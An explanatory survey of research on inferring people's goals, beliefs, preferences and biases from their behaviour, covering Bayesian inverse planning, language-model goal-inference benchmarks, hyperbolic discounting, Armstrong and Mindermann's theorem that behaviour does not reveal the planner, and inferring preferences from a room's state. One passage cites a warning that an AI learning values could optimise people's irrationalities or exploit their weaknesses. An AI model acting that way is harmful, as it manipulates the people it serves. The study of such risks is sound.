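The researchers model the student with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state. The student assigns a probability to each possible arrangement of trucks. He notices whatever is in his line of sight, apart from occasional lapses, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. He then chooses his next step with the Boltzmann formula, based on the total reward he expects under his updated beliefs.

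The observer runs this model backwards. Each truck can have one of seven values, from −20 to 100, which makes 343 possible reward functions. The observer pairs these with a range of possible starting beliefs and calculates how probable the path is for each pair:

$$P(b, r \mid \text{path}) \propto P(\text{path} \mid b, r)\,P(b, r)$$

Here *b* is the student's initial belief and *r* is his reward function. The last term is the observer's starting probability for the pair, which is roughly equal for all pairs. The observer has to infer the belief and the reward function together because a conclusion about one changes the conclusion about the other. In the 2011 paper's example, Harold walks to a library and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book very badly. The second explanation is more plausible at midnight on a Saturday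 than at noon on a Tuesday.

### How well the model matches people

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum made 78 short animations by varying the buildings, the starting point, the trucks present and the path. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before he set off. The researchers shuffled the truck names at random and gave the student a new name and colour each time, so that people wouldn't carry over what they had learned about an earlier student.

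In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) analysed 73 of these scenarios. They left out five in which the student took a needlessly long route to look behind the building, because no combination of beliefs and desires made that route sensible. The table compares their full model with three simpler ones by how closely each model's predictions correlate with people's average ratings (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation).

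| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rule that uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model with free walking fails because passing a truck is no longer a sacrifice. The last row is a bigger problem for the full model, because a simple rule, roughly "he believes in what he walks towards", predicted belief ratings about as well. The rule's predictions fell into two clusters, while people's ratings varied more finely, and it predicted desires worst of all the models. Still, belief ratings alone wouldn't have shown that people reason about minds here.

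The match on desires also rests on less variety than it seems, because the 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "looks, then turns back", and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's correlation with those ratings dropped to 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The model predicts very well how desire ratings differ between the seven types, but there is little sign that it predicts differences within a type.

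A second experiment reversed the problem. The instructions gave the student's preferences, Afghan food over Burmese and Burmese over Colombian, and 176 people had to work out where the three carts were. The Afghan and Burmese carts might also be closed. In one of the 19 scenarios, the student sees what is in the north spot, goes to look at the west one, and comes back to eat in the north. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan one in the west, presumably closed. If the Colombian cart had been in the west, he would have gone on to look for Afghan food in the east. The full model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the best simpler model.

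These experiments measure agreement with people, not correctness. The designers chose the paths themselves rather than generating them from a hidden true reward, so the first experiment has no correct answer about what the student wanted.

### Restaurants that may be closed

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) treats the inferences of an ideal Bayesian observer as the correct answers. It replaces the trucks with Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants and describes a person's movements to language models in text. The person at first sees only the Chinese restaurant and has to walk further to find out whether the others are open.

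The ten trajectories combine four routes with different sets of closed restaurants. The person goes straight to the Chinese restaurant, goes on to the Mexican one, continues towards the Japanese one, or gets close enough to see the Japanese one and turns back. The last route appears twice with the same steps. When the Japanese restaurant is closed, turning back towards the Chinese one suggests that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When it is open, no firm ranking explains the walk.

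The researchers first gave GPT-4o this pair with 20 possible explanations, all equally likely at the start, so the right explanation in the closed case began at 5 percent. When they simply asked for updated probabilities, GPT-4o lowered it to 1.2 percent. Two more elaborate prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, made GPT-4o more confident that the person preferred Chinese food. A learner makes this error when it ignores the person's beliefs and considers only where the person ends up.

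The paper's own method, LAIP, splits the work between a language model and ordinary code. For each explanation, the model estimates how likely each available move would be if that explanation were true, given what the person can see. The code then applies Bayes' rule to the move the person made. The probability of the right explanation rose to 48.4 percent when the restaurant was closed and fell to 0.3 percent when it was open.

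In the test with all ten trajectories, the ideal observer assumes that people believe each restaurant has a 95 percent chance of being open and that they move at random 1 percent of the time. The table shows the correlation between each language model's probabilities and the ideal observer's.

| Language model | Asked directly | Asked to think step by step | With LAIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
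| GPT-4o mini | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.15 | −0.21 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA 3-70B | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA 3-8B | −0.11 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Mixtral | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 | no result | no result | 0.68 |

The high scores in the last column are partly built in, because LAIP performs the same kind of calculation as the answer key. The language model only has to predict where someone who wants, say, Japanese food would go next. GPT-4o mini could evidently do that but couldn't infer the wish from the move. Given the separate estimates, GPT-4o could also do the Bayesian arithmetic (0.97), but GPT-3.5 fell to −0.02.

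Gelpí and colleagues also tried LAIP on the goal questions in MMToM-QA, a benchmark about a person searching an apartment for an object. People answered 74.0 percent correctly, GPT-4 alone 34.0 percent and GPT-4 with LAIP 67.5 percent. On questions where the person's beliefs have changed during the search, GPT-4 alone scored 2.7 percent. Guessing between the two answers offered would score about 50 percent, so GPT-4 was consistently drawing the wrong conclusion.

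The original food-truck animations are hard for language models too. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, gave all 78 to three models as pictures with written instructions. GPT-4o's correlation with people's ratings was 0.15 for desires and −0.03 for beliefs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as badly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 0.45 and 0.52. When Gemini instead translated each scene into a small formal model and left the inference to a Bayesian program, the correlations rose to 0.75 and 0.80. Gemini did no better when it was given the formal model but had to do the inference itself, so difficulty reading the pictures doesn't fully explain the difference.

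### Results from 2026

Newer models do much better in some settings than in others. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used models to infer a person's goal from their actions and guide a helper. In a simulated household, where the goal might be to set the table or fill the dishwasher, the person finished 17.7 percent faster with Gemini 3 Flash and 9.4 percent faster with GPT-5.2. With 12 human participants instead of simulated ones, people finished 23.4 percent faster with Gemini.

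On a plain grid, where a simulated person wants to put two of eight coloured blocks together, neither model produced any speedup. The models' guesses kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. The grid is a purer test of inference from action than household tasks, where goals are easier to guess from general knowledge of what people do in kitchens. On the grid, every pair of colours is equally likely, so almost all the evidence is in the person's movements.

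MindZero trains small models for this task without telling them the right answers. It rewards a model for proposing goals that make the observed actions probable, and for considering several possibilities. It must also penalise implausible goals, because a model can otherwise score well by proposing that the person wants every object in the house. A trained model with 8 billion parameters achieved a 24.5 percent speedup on the grid.

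The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The trained model's instructions correctly stated that the person always fetches the nearer block first, and the large models didn't get this hint. Zhang and colleagues also ran the large models without extended reasoning, because a helper has to react quickly. The zeros are better evidence that this kind of test is hard than evidence that today's best models fail it, since labs have released stronger models than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 since then.

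### When two states of mind predict different paths

The trucks test belief inference because a student who wants Mexican food and expects to find it takes a different path from one who likes Korean food best. Two states of mind can also lead to the same path, for example when a student goes straight to the Korean truck, and then even an ideal observer can't tell which one he has.

Including false beliefs in a scenario is not enough to test whether a learner can infer them. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places and wrongly believe that some of them are closed. Because the pedestrians are simulated, their true beliefs and preferences are known. The researchers trained a neural network to infer both and to predict where each pedestrian was heading. It scored only 33 percent on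 finding the false beliefs, on a measure that also penalises false alarms and gives 0 to a learner that always answers "open". When the researchers removed the part of the network that infers beliefs, its predictions of destinations changed by less than 1 percentage point. A test that scored only destinations would therefore have given nearly the same mark to a learner that inferred beliefs and to one that didn't.

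### What the scenario holds fixed

The observer in the food-truck scenario knows the map and what the student can see from each square. The animations shaded the area hidden from the student. Without that knowledge, the observer couldn't tell when the student discovered the Lebanese truck, and the student's turn would be much weaker evidence of what the student wanted. Knowing the rules matters as much as knowing the layout. Ying and colleagues showed people a player walking towards a key in a maze, and people's guesses about which gem the player wanted changed under instructions that one key could open several doors.

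The scenario also supplies a short, complete list of options. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out that people have to work out the alternatives before they can interpret a choice, and that standard tests skip this step. Two people who share one burrito may be close friends, or the truck may have run out of food. The model also assumes that the student is looking for lunch. Meeting a colleague behind the building would explain his walk just as well, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

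Finally, the student's desires stay fixed for the whole walk. If they could change, he might have set out for Lebanese food and stopped wanting it at the corner, and his path would no longer be evidence that he wanted the Mexican truck. Doering and colleagues make the same assumption over a longer period. When a pedestrian has recently avoided a place they used to visit, the network infers that they think it is closed, though a real pedestrian might just be tired of the food.

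## The doughnut shop and the chocolate auction: telling mistakes from preferences

The student looking for lunch didn't know where every truck was, but he planned well with what he knew. Real people also plan badly, often in predictable ways. Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and a learner that treats their choices as roughly sensible will conclude that they want to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds a scenario around such a weakness.

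Alice is looking for somewhere to eat on a small grid. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop, and another branch of the doughnut shop is slightly closer to her starting point. She sets off towards the café but stops at the doughnut shop on the way and eats there. Her route is a poor choice whether she prefers the café or doughnuts, because she never reaches the café and the other branch was closer. Beth starts from the same place and takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

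### How temptation changes the arithmetic

Evans and colleagues explain both walks with hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience from psychology. A reward that is *d* steps away counts for only a fraction of its full value:

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

Here *k* measures how impatient the person is. If *k* is 1 and the steps are days, the person prefers 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow, which counts for only 55. But they prefer 110 dollars in 31 days, which counts for 3.44, to 100 dollars in 30 days, which counts for 3.23. When day 30 arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the 100 dollars. Ordinary discounting, which reduces the value by the same percentage for every day of delay, never causes such a reversal.

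An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the two walks. Suppose *k* is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 to both women, and a meal at the café is worth 18. The closer doughnut branch is 7 steps from the start. The café is 10 steps away by the short route and 12 by the long one. The short route passes the other doughnut branch after 8 steps.

| Option | Value at the start | Value one step from the shop on the short route |
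|---|---|---|
| Nearest doughnut | 10/8 = 1.25 | 10/2 = 5 |
| Café by the short route | 18/11 = 1.64 | 18/4 = 4.5 |
| Café by the long route | 18/13 = 1.38 | |

Alice is what economists call naive. She assumes she will rank the options later as she ranks them now, so she takes the short route, but one step from the shop she finds she would rather have the doughnut. Beth is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own change of mind. She knows the short route would end in a doughnut, so she compares the long route with the nearest doughnut and chooses the long route.

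A learner that knows how impatient the women are can infer a lot from these walks. Alice's walk shows that the café is worth between about 14 and 20 to her, because she would have gone straight to the closer branch if it were worth less and resisted the shop if it were worth more. Beth's detour narrows the range to between 16 and 20. A patient person with the same tastes would walk to the café, which would show only that it is worth more than 10.

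Chan and colleagues found that this advantage is common. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness and optimism. For seven of them, a learner with the correct model could infer more from an irrational demonstrator than from a perfectly rational one, at one or more strengths of the irrationality. In their driving example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake.

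The learner needs a roughly correct model of the person's bias, though. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated a systematic bias as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. Modelling the right kind of bias, even without its exact strength, worked better than assuming noise.

### What the model concluded, and what people did

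Evans and colleagues' learner infers beliefs and preferences together, as the food-truck observer does, but it also infers how impatient the person is and how randomly they choose. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and regretted afterwards.

From Alice's walk, the learner infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If there is a closed noodle shop and Beth may not know that it is closed, her walk could also mean that she was heading there and settled for the café.

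Three outings by one person give the clearest comparison with a simpler model. The person eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by Beth's detour. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. The simpler model, which assumes consistency, infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise, so its predictions of what the person will do next are also very uncertain.

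When 50 people saw the same three outings, 27 of them (54 percent) said the person preferred the café. This is weak evidence that people reason as the model does, because a group guessing at random would often split that way. It is better evidence that people don't simply count meals, since almost all of them would then have answered "doughnuts".

Another experiment gives stronger support. Its 120 participants knew that the person had accurate information, and had already seen two outings that suggested a preference for the café. They rated giving in to temptation the most plausible explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation the most plausible explanation of Beth's. Without that background, people who wrote their own explanations mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation fits these walks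 only if the values of the café and the doughnuts lie in a narrow range.

The model assumes that the undiscounted values are what the person really wants. This is reasonable, but Alice's walk doesn't prove it. She might say that she wanted a doughnut all along and that her healthy plan was the mistake.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI trained on behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. An assistant that judged what Alice values by counting her purchases would bring her more doughnuts. They add that correct inference is also risky, because an AI that learns what people value will also learn how they go wrong. A company that understood Alice's weakness could use it to decide where to open its next doughnut shop.

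### The pilot of an unreliable rocket

Armstrong had tried to make these distinctions in a later *Goal completion* post about the circular rocket. In this version, the rocket has a fault. On 5 percent of the occasions when the pilot tries to speed up or brake, the acceleration is one unit weaker than the pilot wanted. The station is also five squares wide, so that docking is still practical. Armstrong gives several everyday words a narrow meaning:

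| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Noise | The pilot chooses an action, but the rocket does something else |
| Error | The pilot chooses the wrong action |
| Bias | The pilot follows the wrong plan |
| Prejudice | The pilot has a preference that they would reject if they became aware of it |
| Known prejudice | The pilot is aware of a prejudice but can't correct it |

Noise is the easiest to separate from preference. Suppose the pilot brakes by 1 twice when braking once by 2 would have worked. Either the pilot dislikes hard braking, or they tried to brake by 2 and the rocket fell short. If a pilot without the dislike would always try to brake by 2, one such trip favours the first explanation by 19 to 1, and two favour it by 361 to 1.

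To tell errors from biases, the learner has to watch what happens next. Armstrong imagines a rocket approaching a station. If the rocket were faultless, the best plan would be to speed up for three more turns and then brake. Because some of the braking may fail, the pilot should start braking now, but speeds up instead. A pilot who made an error will try to undo it on the next turn. An overconfident pilot will keep following the plan for a faultless rocket, then make desperate adjustments near the station when the rocket doesn't slow as expected. The pilot may also have sped up because they don't want to dock.

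The pilot may enjoy those last-minute manoeuvres, but further trips can test this. If the plan needs ten more accelerations, all ten will work on about 60 percent of trips. On those trips, an overconfident pilot will arrive perfectly and make no odd manoeuvres, whereas a pilot who enjoys them would probably make them anyway.

A reader pointed out that the pilot who speeds up may not be making a mistake. If a normal turn has a penalty of 1 and a turn of hard braking has a penalty of 10, speeding up to save a turn is worthwhile as long as the chance of then needing hard braking is below 11 percent. If the penalty for hard braking is only 4, the chance can be as high as 33 percent. The learner therefore can't infer whether the pilot is overconfident without information about how much the pilot minds hard braking, which it is also trying to infer.

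To tell prejudices from preferences, Armstrong proposes changing what the pilot knows or how the choice is described. Suppose the pilot flies faster whenever Wagner is playing. The AI could offer, for a small price, to reveal the music before the pilot plans the flight. A pilot who prefers to fly fast to Wagner would want to know, but one with an unconscious habit would have no reason to pay. If the pilot avoids an acceleration of 2 only because they wrongly fear that the rocket will fall apart, they may act differently when the AI calls it "the highest safe acceleration".

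Armstrong had no answer for an overconfident pilot who has picked up habits that compensate for the overconfidence, such as approaching very cautiously and then manoeuvring recklessly at the end. The post doesn't describe a working algorithm. Its tests also rely on choosing the simplest explanation, such as that the pilot is competent but occasionally slips, and Armstrong later came to think that simplicity isn't enough.

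### The chocolate auction

He illustrates the problem with a person bidding for chocolate. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to you. The person values their favourite kind at €40 and the other kind at €30. The auctioneer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". Before the person bids, the auctioneer also mentions an irrelevant number, either 60 or 0. Anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number just heard, raises the bid by €10 if the number is 60 and lowers it by €10 if it is 0.

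| Announcement | Bid if the person prefers milk | Bid if the person prefers dark |
|---|---|---|
| 60, "sweet" | €50 | €40 |
| 0, "sweet" | €30 | €20 |
| 60, "sour" | €40 | €50 |
| 0, "sour" | €20 | €30 |

So far the two preferences lead to different bids. But the drift towards 60 or 0 might be a preference instead of a bias, if the person gets €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price near a number they have just heard. There may also be a connotation bias, where the pleasant word "sweet" adds €10 to a bid and the unpleasant word "sour" subtracts €10. Before any anchoring, a person who prefers dark chocolate and has this bias bids €40 for milk and €30 for dark, just like someone who prefers milk and doesn't have it. The effect of the words might be a preference too, if chocolate tastes better to the person when somebody calls it sweet.

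Six different people therefore make exactly the bids in the "prefers milk" column:

| Biases | Preferences besides the chocolate itself | Favourite chocolate without a description |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | None | Milk |
| None | Likes naming a price near the number | Milk |
| Connotation | Likes naming a price near the number | Dark |
| Anchoring and connotation | None | Dark |
| None | Likes naming a price near the number, and likes chocolate described as sweet | Dark |
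| Anchoring | Likes chocolate described as sweet | Dark |

A learner that has seen every bid still needs about 2.6 bits of information to identify the right person. An assistant that has to buy unlabelled chocolate can't tell which kind to get.

An obvious response is to run another experiment. The auctioneer could call the dark chocolate "full-bodied" instead of "sour", or let the bidder choose the number. Someone who enjoys naming prices near the number would choose 0, so they could enjoy naming a low price. Someone who knows about their anchoring bias would cancel its effect by choosing the amount they already meant to bid. Someone unaware of the bias might choose at random.

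Armstrong thinks such experiments help only because the people who design them already know a lot about people. Suppose the bidder chooses 40, their own valuation. A learner can still describe them as perfectly rational by adding another preference, for naming numbers close to their real valuation when asked. This explanation seems contrived to us because we assume that people want money, spend it fairly sensibly and can sometimes notice their own biases. A learner without these assumptions has no reason to reject the explanation.

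The experiment is still useful when the designer gives the learner a fixed list of possibilities. If the six people in the table are the only candidates, a choice of 40 counts strongly against those who like naming a price near the number. Armstrong's argument applies to a learner that can keep adding candidates.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the planner

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a theorem. They describe a person with a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair of planner and reward function fits the person's policy π if

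$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. Even a learner that knows exactly what Alice would do in every situation can't rule out any account of what she wants. It could describe her in any of these ways:

- She wants nothing, and simply has a habit of making these moves.
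- She wants to make exactly these moves, and succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly these moves, and fails every time.
- She has the opposite of her true preferences, and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever she wants.

Varying the distance to a café can narrow down the preferences of someone known to be rational, but it can't remove this ambiguity, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of the person's behaviour. The ambiguity could also be harmful, because whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

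Armstrong also gives an example in which knowing the agent's complete program doesn't settle what it prefers. The agent keeps pressing one button until somebody flips a switch, then presses another. It may like the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes. It may like the second, and the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch may change what it likes.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description that fits the policy must contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. A short program can turn the policy into any of the first three descriptions of Alice, so all three are close to that minimum. The fourth needs only two more minus signs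 than the true one. We therefore can't reliably distinguish what Alice wants from its exact opposite by preferring the simpler description.

They also conjecture, but can't prove, that the true description is considerably more complex than the first three. For example, it has to record that anchoring affects people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine.

One critic thought the argument proved too much. A physicist could also explain everything that happens with an empty starting universe and a "law" that lists every event. That explanation is useless, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity can't guide physics. The critic added that the true description of a person may be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate their behaviour, since a messy brain produces that behaviour.

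Armstrong replied that physicists try to predict events, which corresponds to learning the policy, and he agreed that a learner can do that. Dividing the policy into wants and mistakes is a separate step. He compared the two descriptions to zipped files. If one file unpacks to a picture and the other to the same picture plus a large second one, the file with two pictures has to be bigger unless the second picture can easily be derived from the first. The second picture represents the full record of a person's biases.

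The critic is right that nobody has shown that a person's biases are hard to infer from their behaviour, but the argument from reversed preferences doesn't depend on this. The two extra minus signs might make the reversed description slightly longer, but the difference is so small that another choice of programming language could remove it. Rohin Shah, who introduced a republished version of Armstrong's argument, pointed out that the proof relies on one particular measure of simplicity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models. He still thought it suggested that those methods would fail too.

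### How much a learner needs to assume

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer preferences. In the discussion with the critic, Armstrong said that two bits of information would rule out the absurd descriptions above, but he expected others, almost as absurd, to take their place.

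*Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests telling an AI that already understands human concepts to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. When a commenter asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, the author said no, but expected it to come much closer than other approaches. This is more practical now, since language models learn from large amounts of text in which people explain one another's behaviour.

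*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in learning the biases from data. It used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. The six kinds of demonstrator were perfect, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, and each also had a noisy version. A neural network served as the planner, and the researchers tried two modest assumptions.

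One method gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. The learner used those to model how the demonstrator planned, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The other method gave the learner no true rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was nearly rational. It trained the network to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

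| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect behaviour | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that starts near-rational, then learns | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network that learns with no such assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |
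| Exact calculation that assumes perfect behaviour | 96 | 48 | 72 |

The fifth row illustrates the theorem. Shah told the podcast AXRP (2020) that a network trained only to match human behaviour finds a planner and a reward that together produce the right actions, but that the reward is pretty much arbitrary. This network was also the best at predicting behaviour, so a test that scored only predictions would have ranked it first. When the walls moved, it predicted 72 percent of the perfect demonstrator's actions, while no other method exceeded 64 percent.

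Both modest assumptions removed most of that failure. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because replacing exact planning with a neural network hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. That holds for demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation scored 96 despite ignoring their biases, but it scored only 48 with noisy demonstrators. The paper doesn't report an exact calculation that allows for noise, which would have been a fairer comparison.

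A learner can also score well on these grids without inferring every preference. Once it finds the best square, it can go there and stay, even if it doesn't know what the other squares are worth.

Both methods assume that a person plans the same way in every task, which the paper calls a strong assumption. A person's biases about money may differ from their biases about food. *What are biases anyway* adds that "bias" covers many things, including processes that change a person's preferences, and that a formal model of some biases may be unable to express others. For example, a fixed planner can't represent a person who gets better with practice.

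### Demonstrators who are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by researchers at Berkeley, gives the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. A recommendation system that treats every early choice as a considered preference will misunderstand them. The paper studies what a system inferring someone's preferences can guarantee as it observes them for longer.

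The answers depend on how the demonstrator learns. For one kind of demonstrator, the average reward missed per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero over time. The other kind stays Boltzmann-rational while their estimates of the rewards improve.

| What the learner tries to recover | Demonstrator who eventually wastes almost nothing | Boltzmann demonstrator with improving estimates |
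|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Open in the paper |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person would choose each option | Impossible | Open in the paper |
| The value of every option | Impossible | Guaranteed |

Here "guaranteed" means that the learner's average error shrinks towards zero, and "impossible" means that no method can ensure this for every such demonstrator. The results are the same for a single repeated choice and for a world with many states.

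The impossibility proof uses a person who picks the same option every time. This person may like only that option or like all the options equally, and the choice is optimal in both cases. With two options, the rewards could be 1 and 0, or one half each. Observing more choices can't distinguish the two cases, so any estimate of the rewards will be wrong in at least one of them.

The guarantee for the best option has an equally simple proof. The learner assumes that the demonstrator's last choice is the one they like best. If no single choice can lose more than 1 unit of reward, the learner's total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most 1 unit. But the learner is only copying the demonstrator one step late, which doesn't help when the film the demonstrator would have chosen isn't available. The paper similarly notes that a reward function that identifies only the best action may be of little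 use in practice.

The Boltzmann demonstrator reveals more because they keep choosing worse options sometimes. The learner counts how often the demonstrator picks each option and reverses the Boltzmann formula. If they choose thrillers 73 percent of the time and comedies 27 percent, and β is 1, thrillers are worth about 1 more to them than comedies. Choices made while the demonstrator was still exploring distort the counts, but become a smaller share over time. If the demonstrator's own average error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices, the learner's does too, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The guarantee is weaker when the demonstrator rarely chooses some options, and it applies only once they have tried them all.

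The open entries are a smaller gap than they look, because the guarantee for values already gives one for the best option in a single repeated choice. If the learner's estimate of each option's value is off by at most some small amount, the option it ranks highest can fall short of the true best by at most twice that amount. The paper's conjectures, if true, would give bounds that don't get worse when the person rarely chooses an option.

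These guarantees all assume that the learner knows which kind of demonstrator it is watching, so they don't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. The Boltzmann assumption is also demanding, as the Berkeley paper acknowledges. To choose randomly in exactly these proportions, a person would need to know precisely how good every option is.

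## The unbroken vase: inferring preferences from the state of a room

In all the scenarios so far, the learner watches somebody act. A household robot may not get that chance before its first job, because people switch it on in a home where they have lived for years. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that the home itself is evidence of what its residents want, since they have already arranged it to suit themselves.

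The main example is a room laid out as a small grid. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase in its way. The robot knows that walking over the vase would break it, but its instructions give it no reason to avoid it. It has never seen Alice move, but it can see that the vase is intact even though she has been walking around the room. Somebody who didn't care about the vase would probably have broken it by now. The room also has carpets, which look the same whether or not Alice walks on them, so their condition is no evidence of whether she likes walking on them.

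### From a room to a reward

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a version of the method that is far too slow to use but makes the logic clear. It simulates what Alice would have done under every possible reward function and keeps the functions that could have led to the room's current state. Few reward functions lead to an intact vase, because keeping it intact takes effort. But dust gathers on its own under nearly all of them, so we learn almost nothing about Alice's preferences from a dusty vase.

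The practical version is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The learner assumes that Alice acted for *T* steps before the robot arrived, that she was Boltzmann-rational, and that her reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of broken vases. For any reward function $r$, the probability of the present state $s_0$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the pasts that end in it:

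$$P(s_0 \mid r) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\tau \mid r)$$

Here τ is one possible trajectory. The learner computes this sum one time step at a time, so it doesn't have to list each past separately. It then adjusts the weights in small steps that make the present state more probable. A prior that favours weights near zero discourages large weights that the state of the room doesn't support.

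This small example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Alice has crossed the room once, either by the direct route, which takes 4 steps and goes through the vase, or by the route around it, which takes 6. Each step reduces her reward by 1, β is 1, and she chooses between whole routes. The learner starts with three equally likely hypotheses.

| What a broken vase is worth to Alice | Probability that the vase is still whole | Learner's belief afterwards |
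|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| +5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The evidence comes from the two extra steps, just as it came from the longer walk to the far café.

Suppose the two routes are equally long and one crosses the carpet. If walking on carpet is worth 3 to Alice, she takes that route with probability 0.95 and the bare one with probability 0.05. If it is worth −3, the probabilities are reversed. The room looks the same afterwards whichever route she takes, so the learner adds the probabilities of the two routes and gets 1 under both hypotheses.

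The two questions can interfere with each other, though. If the way around the vase crosses the carpet, an Alice who values carpet at 5 and doesn't care about vases will leave the vase whole with the same probability of 0.95. Something similar happened in the experiments, where most of the likely routes to Alice's door crossed a carpet and RLSP wrongly gave carpets a small positive weight.

### The test rooms

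Such a learner is awkward to test because the reward it infers nearly always ranks the present state highest. A robot that pursued only this reward would usually avoid breaking anything just by standing still. Shah and colleagues therefore give the robot a stated reward that omits part of the true one, add the inferred reward, and measure how much true reward the robot earns.

"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compares RLSP with three other methods. The first follows the stated reward alone. The second adds a penalty for any change in the room's features. The third, relative reachability, instead adds a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

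| Room | Stated reward alone | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Batteries, easy version | Passes | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes |
| Batteries, hard version | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
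| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The first room is a weak test of inference, since a robot penalized for any change to the room also passes. The second room adds a toy train that runs around a track by itself and breaks if the robot steps on it. This tests whether a method can distinguish changes the robot causes from changes that would happen anyway. The penalized robot breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place.

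In the apple room, the stated reward is zero, so the robot has to work out what its task is. The basket was empty at the start and now holds two apples, which can't have got there by themselves. RLSP infers that Alice wants apples in the basket, and the robot picks more. The other methods can't pass this test, because a penalty never gives a robot a reason to start a task.

The battery room contains an irreversible change that Alice wants. The train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and nobody replaces used batteries. The room started with two spare batteries and now has one. In the easy version the stated reward includes the running train, and in the hard version it includes only the door. Both penalty methods treat using up a battery as damage. RLSP's robot fetches the battery, waits at the door, and leaves the door only to deliver the battery to the train.

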